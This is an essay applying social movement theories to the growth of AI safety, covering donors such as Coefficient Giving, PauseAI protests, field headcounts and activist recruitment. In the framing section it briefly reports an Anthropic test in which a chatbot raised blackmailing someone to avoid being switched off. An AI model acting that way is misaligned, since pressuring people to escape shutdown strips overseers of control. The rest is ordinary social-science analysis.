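# Social movement theory and the rise of AI safety

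## Four theories of social movements and the dispute over why AI safety grew

AI safety is the research, advocacy and policy work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. A few online communities took up the subject in the early 2000s. By 2026 it had become a funded research field with access to governments, and people were marching in the streets about it. For decades, sociologists and political scientists have studied how causes gain members, money and influence, and their theories offer competing explanations for growth like this.

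### From online forums to street protests

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed advanced AI as an existential risk, a threat to the survival or long-term future of humanity. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, dates the community that formed around this concern to the early 2000s. The online forum LessWrong opened in 2009, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the philosophical worry into five technical research problems. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, took up AI risk as a cause, and technology donors began to give. The Philadelphia Inquirer's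 *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026) puts their spending over the past decade at hundreds of millions of dollars.

In 2021 former OpenAI staff founded a rival AI company, Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist causes through the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. Later the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up an AI Safety Institute the same month. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models.

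In the spring of 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the attack. On 21 November PauseAI marched through London. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) reported hundreds. On 5 December the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, led hundreds more through the city. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance and data centres among the grievances and did not mention extinction. Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för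 paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) reported that several hundred people gathered in Stockholm the same day for a PauseAI protest.

### Ideas, money and AI progress

The ideas-versus-money dispute is the disagreement over whether AI safety grew because its arguments persuaded people or because rich donors paid for it.

Defenders of ideas can begin with dates. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that ever more capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" nearer, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. No AI safety donors existed then, and the people who took up the subject on forums four decades later had few jobs to gain by it. The donors themselves are a harder problem for the other side. Someone who gives a fortune to prevent extinction has presumably come to think extinction possible, and if so the money is a result of persuasion and can hardly be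 an alternative to it. (That inference is a little too quick. The Inquirer notes that two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic, so belief need not be the only motive.)

Wiener's date also supports the view that money explains the field's growth. If the argument was available in 1960 and the field took another half-century to appear, then the argument alone was not enough. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) describes how donors added professional forecasting, research, career advice that steered young people into AI safety jobs, and prize competitions with pools of up to $1 million, some of them attached to academic computer science conferences. Newcomers with no attachment to effective altruism still had to pass through institutions that its adherents had shaped. On this account, many worries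 about AI had good arguments behind them, and donors determined which one people could build a career on, without needing to bribe anyone. David Sacks, formerly the White House official for AI, makes a cruder version of the argument, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. There is some evidence that money buys an audience. The Inquirer reports that all the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. But viewers are not necessarily persuaded. After a decade of giving aimed mostly at elites, the public still ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety.

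A third answer is that AI progress drove the growth, and that both the arguments and the grants would have stayed marginal without it. A reader made this case in a comment under Ahmed's essay in November 2023. She wrote that effective altruists had been interested in AI risk long before it went mainstream, but now that some of the risks looked imminent, computer security specialists and even the British prime minister were paying attention. She expected the newcomers to outnumber the effective altruists soon. AI progress explains the timing of the growth better than either rival answer does. It also explains why people joined who had not been funded by safety donors or persuaded on forums.

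AI progress explains less well why people would fear extinction first, since the same chatbots have also alarmed people about jobs, copyright, surveillance and electricity. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that inventions usually act as catalysts. The printing press made the mass spread of Reformation ideas possible, but somebody had to have the ideas and organise around them. Drawing on movement research, he holds that mobilisation depends jointly on ideas, organisational resources and political opportunities. This is very likely true, but it settles little because any large cause has some of each. The dispute is over which of the three was missing while AI safety was not growing, and which arrived just before it grew.

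### Four theories and the views they replaced

Until about 1970, most American sociologists explained the origin of a movement by the psychology of the people who joined it. In *Social Movements*, their 1988 survey of the field, McAdam, McCarthy and Zald sort this older work into schools. Collective behaviour theorists, whose tradition goes back to Gustave Le Bon's writing on crowds, stressed the new norms and values that emerge among people acting together. Mass society theorists pointed to the anxiety of isolated individuals. Relative deprivation theorists thought people protested when they saw their own group doing worse than another. All of these theories held that movements begin with distress.

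The protests of the 1960s did not fit this picture well. Meyer (2004) writes in *Protest and Political Opportunities* that scholars of the 1950s had fascism in mind and treated movements as irrational. But Kenneth Keniston found in 1968 that leaders of American student protest groups were psychologically better adjusted than their less active colleagues, and Frank Parkin found that members of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament tended to belong to many other organisations. These findings suggested that protesters' state of mind was a poor explanation for why they protested.

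Resource mobilization is the theory that movements rise when money, staff and organisation become available. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement with supporters, provided somebody organises it well and an established elite group lends its resources. Theorists in this tradition therefore ask who gives the time and money to act, rather than why people are angry. The economist Mancur Olson had shown that this is a puzzle, because everyone enjoys a collective good such as a new law whether or not they worked for it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. McCarthy and Zald's best example is Medicare, the American public health insurance for the elderly. Older people needed money for medical care, but a lobbying group created by the trade union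 federation AFL-CIO organised them only after the bill was before Congress and the doctors' association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. The theory also emphasises "conscience constituents", who support a cause on behalf of others. This suits AI safety, since many of the people it hopes to protect have not been born and cannot organise.

Framing is how activists define a problem, its cause, its remedy and the reason to act, to get others to join them. Researchers turned to it in the mid-1980s to explain how people come to act against a condition they had tolerated. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) criticize two earlier groups of scholars. Those writing before the 1970s had mostly described a movement's beliefs as if they were fixed, and the first resource mobilization theorists had dismissed beliefs as largely irrelevant. Framing theorists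 argue that activists create meaning and keep revising it as they argue with opponents, the press and each other. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, gave the Inquirer an example. One of his videos covered an Anthropic test in which a chatbot had raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views.

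Political opportunity means the features of the political setting, such as open institutions, elite splits and allies, that raise or lower a challenge's chance of success. Peter Eisinger introduced the approach in 1973 to find out why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s while others did not. Riots were most likely in cities that mixed open and closed channels for citizens, because open governments drew complaints into ordinary politics and closed ones repressed or discouraged protest. Resource mobilization researchers had in effect held the political setting constant, and Meyer presents the newer theory as a correction. Sidney Tarrow stated it especially strongly in 1994. *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper, 1999) quotes him as arguing that groups with mild grievances and few resources may mobilize when opportunities open, while groups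 with deep grievances and ample resources may not if they lack opportunities. If he is right, the older grievance theories and resource mobilization both begin their explanations with the wrong factor.

The fourth theory comes from international relations. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim, and whom governments consult when they are uncertain. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, argues that when an issue is too technical for officials to judge, what states take their interests to be can depend on how the specialists they consult represent the issue. He and his collaborators were opposing a view about states rather than crowds. Adler (1992), who studied the American experts behind nuclear arms control, argued against structural realism, which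 explains the conduct of states by the distribution of power among them. Adler also found that the arms control community was several factions with common ground against shared rivals, so an epistemic community need not be harmonious. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, judges that the concept has developed little since 1992 and that most research has kept narrowly to groups of scientists.

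Critics of AI safety have adopted the term "epistemic community" but changed its meaning. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* defines an epistemic community by its shared values and its methods of producing knowledge. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds "overlapping funding networks" to the description. Neither definition requires that officials were uncertain or that they asked for advice. AI safety could therefore be an epistemic community in the critics' sense even if Haas's causal claim does not hold for it.

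### What each theory predicts

Money, members and access rose together in AI safety. Each of the four theories can explain this in hindsight, but they differ on which should have risen first.

| | Resource mobilization | Framing | Political opportunity | Epistemic communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recruitment** | Grants and paid posts come first, then members. | A new message comes first, then members, with funding unchanged. | A political opening or a new threat comes first, then members. | Standing among specialists comes first; experts join before the lay public. |
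| **Funding** | A few large donors come first; a broad base of small donors comes later or never. | Persuasion comes first: donors accept the argument, then give. | An opening comes first, then money to exploit it. | Scientific recognition comes first, then research money, including public money. |
| **Policy access** | Paid staff and organisations come first, then meetings with officials. | Officials adopt the movement's wording first, then admit its people. | A new government, an elite split or an ally comes first, then access, even for a small staff. | Official uncertainty and a request for advice come first, then policy on the experts' terms. |

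Some of these cells are more reliable than others. Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunity* that scholars developed resource mobilization, framing and political process theory (another name for the political opportunity approach) to explain how movements emerge and develop, and that all three are of little help in explaining what movements achieve. Their entries for policy access therefore go beyond the theories' original purpose. Epistemic community theory is about advice to governments, so its entries for recruitment and funding are extrapolations.

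In the political opportunity column, the recruitment and policy rows need to be kept apart. Meyer separates opportunities to mobilize people from opportunities to influence policy because the two can move in opposite directions. In his research on the American movement against nuclear weapons, activists reached the widest public when government policy looked most hostile and the institutional routes to influence had closed. Visible protest was least likely when a president welcomed activists into the White House. AI safety could therefore gain access to policymakers in a year when its marches do poorly, and this would not contradict the theory.

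Resource mobilization and framing can both be right about funding. Suppose a billionaire reads *Superintelligence*, is convinced by it, and pays for a hundred research posts. The donor was persuaded before giving the money, and the money then brought members into the field. Much of the dispute over ideas and money may arise because one side is describing the donor and the other is describing the hundred researchers. To tell the two theories apart, we would need to know whether the researchers already held the view, and were already working on it in their spare time, before the posts existed.

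### Why order and comparison matter

The first test is the order of events, since a cause has to come before its effect. The Medicare case is persuasive because the bill came first, then the organisers, and then the organised elderly. If the elderly had formed their own groups before the unions arrived, the same facts about money and membership would support a grievance theory.

The order of events can mislead, though. Donors sometimes fund a movement because they expect it to grow, and students sometimes train for jobs they expect to exist, so an effect can seem to come before its cause. A third factor can also drive both. The collapse of FTX is hard to interpret for this reason. The Future Fund vanished in November 2022, yet *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* found the community "still going strong". That would count against resource mobilization, except that other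 large donors remained and ChatGPT appeared within weeks. The sequence alone can't show whether the movement survived the loss of money or whether a technological shock made up for it.

Comparison with similar causes helps here because it can hold one factor roughly constant. Eisinger compared cities, and Herbert Kitschelt, in a 1986 study that Meyer summarises, compared movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt argued that activists turned to confrontation where the state shut them out and worked through institutions where it let them in. AI safety can be compared with AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. Both groups saw the same advances in AI but drew on different networks, so if AI progress drove growth, both causes should have grown. AI safety can also be compared with effective altruists'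 efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. Those causes shared a moral argument and a community with AI safety, but their technologies moved at a different pace. If effective altruist ideas and money were enough, all three causes should have grown in much the same way. A third comparison is between activists in London and Washington, who face the same AI models under different governments. None of these comparisons is clean, since people and money move between the causes, but each could provide evidence against a different explanation.

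Political opportunity theory has the longest record of tests, and the results are discouraging. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, describe its promise as predicting how activism varies over time and between institutional settings. Meyer's review lists eleven studies that test it against rival explanations. Five support it, four go against it and two are mixed, and in two of the five favourable studies the "opportunity" was a threat. In one unfavourable study, of protest by homeless people in American cities, resources and hardship explained mobilization and political opportunity did not. Grievance theories therefore still have some support. This matters for the AI safety dispute because the third answer, that people acted because the danger grew, is a grievance theory. In a larger exercise in 2002, Jeff Goodwin had a team of scholars code a hundred books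 on different movements. They found one or more of four standard opportunity variables in only 59, and in at least a third of the cases where opportunities mattered, those opportunities were shrinking. Goodwin conceded that his coders often disagreed.

If both expanding and shrinking opportunities explain protest, no observation could have counted against the theory. William Gamson and Meyer had already warned in 1996 that the concept was "in danger of becoming a sponge". Goodwin and Jasper argue that the theory is true by definition if opportunity means anything that affects people's chance to act together, but that it fails to explain most actual movements if opportunity means a short list of political conditions. They cite a study of the American campaign against intervention in Central America that counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the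 campaigners were protesting against his policies.

The other theories can be stretched in the same way. McCarthy and Zald count labour as a resource along with money, so a crowd of unpaid volunteers would confirm resource mobilization as well as a large grant would. The resource mobilization column therefore has to mean money, paid staff and formal organisation. A framing theorist can always say that the winning message resonated, so evidence for framing has to include a dated change of message followed by a surge in members. Experts look authoritative once a government has taken their advice, so evidence of their standing has to come from before the government invited them to advise it. For political opportunity, the useful evidence is what Meyer calls "missed opportunities", times when activists could have mobilized successfully but did not. A year in which governments were open to AI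 safety and no one took advantage would show that the movement lacked something other than opportunity.

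## Philanthropic funding of AI safety since 2015

McCarthy and Zald define a social movement as any set of opinions in a population that favours changing some part of society. Such a movement can exist without offices or employees, as AI safety more or less did when it consisted mainly of discussion on internet forums. A movement organisation is a formal body that adopts the movement's goals and tries to achieve them. All the organisations with the same broad goal form a movement "industry" and compete for money and labour, roughly as firms compete for customers. Distinguishing opinions from organisations lets McCarthy and Zald explain how an industry can grow while the number of believers stays the same, for example because the believers have become richer.

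McCarthy and Zald also distinguish adherents, who believe in a cause, from constituents, who give it time or money. An issue entrepreneur notices that a cause has well-off adherents and builds an organisation to raise money from them, sometimes defining the grievance as well. Conscience constituents, such as white donors to the civil rights movement, give on behalf of others and usually have more money than the people they want to help. McCarthy and Zald therefore expected the wealth of such sympathisers to predict new organisations, however poor the beneficiaries were. They also expected problems, because rich sympathisers care about many causes and can drop any of them, and because an organisation with no beneficiaries among its supporters has a weak claim to speak for the beneficiaries.

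AI safety's donors only partly fit the category of conscience constituents, who support a movement without standing to benefit from its success. Donors who think AI may kill everyone presumably think it may kill them too, so they would benefit like anybody else. They are conscience constituents only on behalf of people not yet born. This does not undermine the claim about wealth, which requires only that a small number of believers control a great deal of money.

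### Foundation money and Black protest

Research on the American civil rights movement undermined early resource mobilization theorists' view that a movement needed elite money before it could achieve much. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert combined newspaper reports of Black protest with records of outside grants to civil rights organisations. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides that cover the study, protest came first and the money followed. Funders favoured moderate organisations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and cut their giving after 1973, once disruption had died down. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the grants had "channeled" organisations in a moderate direction, but not that foundations had bought the movement off. Some funders knowingly supported militant groups, apparently because they wanted to help them,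 and the money did not seem to distract activists from the Black Power agenda.

*How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement* (Elkind 2015) describes two ways channelling works. Funders choose groups that seek change through institutions, and those groups then outgrow the disruptive ones. Funders also encourage grantees to professionalise, and organisations with paid staff and a hierarchy tend to avoid disruption. Both can happen without donors intending to moderate a movement. Some scholars think channelling weakens movements whose main power is disruption, while Suzanne Staggenborg found that professional organisations can hold coalitions together and keep a movement alive when few people are participating.

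Jenkins doubted McCarthy and Zald's account of movement entrepreneurs even before the study with Eckert. In *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, Jenkins (1983) argued that how far a group can mobilize depends mainly on its existing organisation. If that is right, LessWrong and the effective altruist groups may have mattered more to AI safety than the first large donations did.

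### From Musk's gift to the collapse of FTX

Philanthropic funding for AI safety came before organized protest. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. That July the institute awarded about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams chosen by competition. By the time PauseAI started in 2023, donors had been funding AI safety research for eight years, so this funding could not have begun as an attempt to pacify the group.

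Open Philanthropy became the largest funder in the field. It began as a giving vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched in 2011 (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls that the organisation began funding AI safety in 2015, when the work felt highly speculative. There were few people to fund and no clear strategy, so most of the money went to training and new research centres.

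This is a mixed result for resource mobilization theory. A donor was ready to pay, but the field still grew slowly because hardly anyone could do the work. McCarthy and Zald would reply that labour is also a resource, but stretching the theory in this way makes it impossible to test. In the case of one early grant, however, people came before money, which fits Jenkins's account. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford-affiliated students had started as a side project. The students already believed in the cause and were working on it. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. The grant turned the side project into an institution, which is now called MATS and takes around 100 fellows at a time.

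The second large source of money, FTX's Future Fund, lasted less than a year. It launched in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million across its causes, including AI safety. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Grantees lost money they had planned around, and some had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay the bankrupt estate about $27 million.

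Resource mobilization theory predicts that fewer organisations would be founded after FTX collapsed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists AI safety organisations by founding year, which allows a rough check. It includes fourteen technical research groups founded in 2022, ten in 2023 and fifteen in 2024. For policy, governance and advocacy groups, the figures are four, seven and eleven. The dip in technical groups fits the prediction, while the steady rise in the others looks more like an effect of ChatGPT. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because the numbers are small, the list has few organisations that failed, and some of the new policy bodies were parts of governments, which never depended on FTX.

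### Headcounts and yearly totals

McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research. The estimate for 2025 is about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The number of technical researchers grew slowly from 2010 until around 2020 and rapidly afterwards. This acceleration began about five years after the first large grants and before ChatGPT's release, so public alarm about ChatGPT cannot have caused it. AI progress could have, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The non-technical workforce began growing faster around 2023.

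The technical figures are consistent, since a doubling in three years is about 26% a year and McAleese's fitted growth rate is 21%. But non-technical growth from 100 to 500 would be about 71% a year, whereas the fitted rate is roughly 30%, which would have produced only about 220 people. Much of the apparent fivefold growth probably comes from a more complete list of organisations. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the list. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics.

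The list also counts 135 people at British, American and European government bodies and 110 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, though the company figure is surely an undercount. So at least a fifth of the field worked without direct funding from donors in 2025, although donors had paid for some of those people's training.

Funding has grown faster than staff. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Those totals include grants for technical safety research, which rose from $46 million to $157 million. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Comparable yearly figures before 2024 are harder to find. Longterm Wiki quotes an estimate of $336 million for 2017 to 2024,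 about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy gave. Coefficient's figure for 2024 alone is half of that, so the estimate probably uses a narrower definition.

Rich sympathisers have so far been more reliable funders of AI safety than McCarthy and Zald expected. Their theory predicts that donors with wide-ranging concerns will be fickle. Coefficient also funds malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing reform, but AI safety's share of its giving rose, to roughly a third in 2025. A donor's insolvency hurt AI safety grantees in 2022, but the theory's account of divided loyalties does not cover insolvency.

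Coefficient Giving offers two main reasons for the rush. First, its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking now thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, largely because of rapid gains in AI capabilities and AI companies' revenue. Second, many new donors may be coming, and Coefficient wants organisations to grow before the money arrives because they need time to hire and plan. It has also begun looking for founders itself, through a programme named Project Tailwind. Coefficient is thus a rich adherent seeking entrepreneurs, the reverse of what McCarthy and Zald imagined. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute twelve days after the first conversation.

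The expected donors are mostly people who work at AI companies. Anthropic reached a record valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, as global health and animal charities are also preparing to ask for donations. If the co-founders gave AI safety 1% of their pledge each year, that would be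 about $1.1 billion annually, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

### PauseAI's share

PauseAI's budget is tiny by comparison. Da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group has spent under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, or about $13,000 per country per year. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership.) At its August 2026 rate, Coefficient commits $600,000 every hour and a quarter. Its commitments for 2024 and 2025, plus the $1 billion it expects for 2026, come to about $1.5 billion, or roughly 2,500 times what PauseAI has spent.

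The periods do not match exactly, and Coefficient's figures are commitments, some of which grantees will spend over several years. Including other donors would widen the gap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one research organisation.

| Organisation | Main work | Money | Multiple of PauseAI's three-year total |
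|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Protest and civic campaigning | Under $600,000 over three years | 1 |
| FAR.AI | Research and field-building | Over $30 million, secured in 2025 | At least 50 |
| Epoch AI | Data and forecasts on AI progress | $68 million over three years | At least 113 |
| Redwood Research | Technical research | Over $70 million over two years | At least 116 |
| Resolution | Alignment research | $160 million | At least 266 |

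*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* is the source for FAR.AI's figure, and Coefficient Giving for the three below it.

PauseAI looks much larger by headcount than by budget. McAleese credits it with 20 full-time staff, nearly 2% of the whole field. Its $200,000 a year would come to $10,000 each, so either the estimate is too high or most of these people are volunteers. If most are volunteers, the group is hard to explain with resource mobilization theory in the strict sense, which stresses money, paid staff and formal organisation. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, the group's largest protest had drawn 300 people. Some months later its London march drew about 1,000 by Mills's count, more people than McAleese found working in technical research.

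It had not turned them into a lasting organisation, though, and da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out in October 2026. Money seems to matter less for getting people to a march than for employing staff afterwards.

### Channelling or a judgement about what works

Da Rui and Fournes report that some people who share their fear of extinction doubt a mass movement would help. Some think public opinion has little influence on decisions of this kind, or that nobody can build a large movement in time. Others worry that it would turn into a general campaign against AI, or consider a pause unachievable. A donor could hold all of these doubts about what works without wishing to tame anyone. In reply, da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. This is thin evidence,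 because it comes from one politician and da Rui and Fournes were raising funds at the time. Still, there is a gap in the case for spending almost everything on research and policy papers, because officials may believe a briefing and have no reason to act on it.

Coefficient Giving's record outside AI suggests that it has no general dislike of activists. It was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement for more housing, starting with small grants to advocacy groups and a conference. Berger also warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because housing advocates mainly wanted changes to zoning rules, which threatened no company that Coefficient's donors had backed. PauseAI wants to stop the most advanced work at companies including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz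 invested early.

Ordinary philanthropic habits explain part of the gap. According to Devex, American grantmakers put only 10% of their money into advocacy in 2021, and less than 1% of European philanthropic money went to grassroots groups and movement-building. By McAleese's categories, advocacy organisations employ about 7% of the people in AI safety, which is close to the American figure, though comparing staff with dollars is crude. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that many foundations require grantees to register formally as charities, which rules out a lot of grassroots groups. Coefficient's bottleneck is staff time. An overworked grantmaker who can assess either a $70 million proposal or a $200,000 one has a good reason to start with the larger, regardless of their views on protest.

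Some money has gone to public persuasion by other routes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators of AI safety videos. At that rate, PauseAI's three-year budget would last six months. The institute also organised the March 2023 letter that called for a pause. Donors have therefore funded a radical demand, much as some foundations supported Black militants, but they have rarely funded protest to press it.

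A stronger charge than channelling is that money changes what an existing organisation works on. Megan Ming Francis's research, recounted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, found that grants from the Garland Fund gradually moved the agenda of the NAACP, the oldest of the big American civil rights organisations, from racial violence to education. By contrast, the clearest change of direction on McAleese's list was towards advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation and the oldest on the list, ended its technical research in 2024 to make that change. One case cannot rule out less visible shifts elsewhere, since a researcher who drops an idea because no funder would like it leaves no record.

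Tim Bartley's term "field-building" describes the years before 2023 better than "channelling" in Jenkins and Eckert's sense, because there was no protest movement to redirect. Bartley studied the foundations behind sustainable forestry certification and found that they shaped the movement by bringing different kinds of organisations into regular contact around a shared project and a shared idea of appropriate action. Elkind then examined 8,103 grants from five foundations and found that channelling toward moderates did occur but was not the foundations' most important influence on the reproductive health movement. They had also paid for research and networks, brokered introductions and helped activists gain access to the United Nations. Coefficient's grants for training and research centres follow the same pattern. By the time PauseAI appeared, a donor who cared about AI risk could already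 choose among dozens of research groups with track records and budgets.

Since 2023 there has been AI safety protest for funders to redirect, and they can do so without wanting to contain it. If they sincerely judge that research works better than protest and fund it accordingly, research groups grow and protest groups stay small, which is channelling as Elkind describes it. To show that donors also want to contain protest, critics would need further evidence, such as a funder refusing a protest group that its own staff had rated as effective. No such case has come to light.

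### Donors who already believed

The main objection to this account is that the donors had accepted the arguments before they gave, and the evidence suggests they had. Musk recommended Bostrom's book five months before his gift, and Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety seven years before ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders are the best example. Pollard describes Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, then doctoral students, sharing a car to a fellowship event and discussing which charities do the most good. They had nothing to give away at the time, as Kaplan later joked. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. These people believed in strategic giving long before they became rich, so money cannot be the reason they believe in it.

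All of this is consistent with McCarthy and Zald's theory, which allows that donors believe in the causes they fund. Their claim is about what happens among believers, so the way to test it is to compare people who share a belief but have different amounts of money. PauseAI's supporters fear the same catastrophe as Coefficient's staff. They number in the thousands and favour a treaty to halt the most advanced development. Their remedy has only enough money behind it to run a few offices, while the one wealthy believers preferred has hundreds of paid researchers. If persuasion alone built organisations, the number of organisations behind each remedy would be roughly proportional to the number of people who favour it, and it plainly is not.

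The choice to fund research fell to very few people. A defender of ideas could argue that research has the better case and that anyone with money and good judgement would have chosen it, and this may be right. But if Moskovitz and Tuna had found *Superintelligence* unconvincing, the field would probably be much smaller, even though the argument would have been just as good. The donors are also hard to treat as an outside audience for the movement's ideas. Elkind concludes that major funders are themselves movement actors, and McAleese's list supports this by counting Open Philanthropy as an AI safety organisation with 15 staff.

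In the ideas-versus-money dispute, ideas explain why donors give to AI safety at all, and money explains which ideas gain organisations. Neither explains well how much donors give. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that he initially doubted that AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and that continued AI progress reduced his doubts. The arguments and the money had both been available since 2015, but Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and should almost triple in 2026, after models improved faster than he expected.

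Anthropic's employees will soon provide a harder test of whether donors' financial interests shape what they fund. Once they can sell their shares in the spring of 2027, hundreds of newly rich people who already take AI risk seriously will decide what to support, while much of their wealth depends on a company that a pause in AI development would hurt. If those interests do shape funding, many new organisations should appear to do research that AI companies can use, and very few to campaign for a pause, even if the public comes to prefer one. A large gift from Anthropic staff to PauseAI would be good evidence that conviction can override a donor's financial interests.

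## From student group to safety job, and who can afford to join

Donors can pay for research posts, but people must be free to take them. Biographical availability is the absence of ties, such as a full-time job, marriage or children, that make activism harder. McAdam and colleagues trace the idea to McCarthy and Zald, who noticed in 1973 that movements include unusually many students and professionals who set their own hours. These people may be no angrier than anyone else, but they can attend meetings during working hours.

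The sociologist Doug McAdam also separated the cost of activism from its risk. Cost is the time, money and energy that activism takes, and risk is the danger people expect to face for taking part, which McAdam said could be "legal, social, physical, financial, and so forth". Gundelach and Toubøl (2019), in *High- and Low-Risk Activism*, illustrate the difference with donations to refugees, which can cost the giver a few euros or several thousand while the risk barely changes. Work on AI safety is also often high in one and low in the other. Retraining as a safety researcher can take years but carries about the same risk as any other desk job, whereas blocking the door of an AI company takes an afternoon and can lead to arrest.

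### Who went to Mississippi

In 1964 the Freedom Summer project recruited college students to register Black voters in Mississippi, where members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers that June. McAdam (1986), in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, compared the project applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 people, about a quarter of those accepted, who never turned up. The forms are good evidence because applicants filled them in beforehand, so what happened in Mississippi could not have influenced their answers.

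The two groups supported the project equally strongly. But those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work already, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants. McAdam and colleagues reported that they had twice as many strong ties. In McAdam's model, intense belief makes someone inclined to take part, while past activism and supportive friends lead that person to go. This is plausible, since it is presumably harder to back out when a close friend is going.

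Biographical availability explains surprisingly little in this comparison. McAdam found his subjects "remarkably free of personal constraints", and if nearly all of them were available, availability can't explain why some stayed at home. It may explain who applied, but McAdam had no forms from people who never applied. Comparing applicants only with each other was also likely to make belief look unimportant, because few people apply to spend a summer in danger for a cause they doubt.

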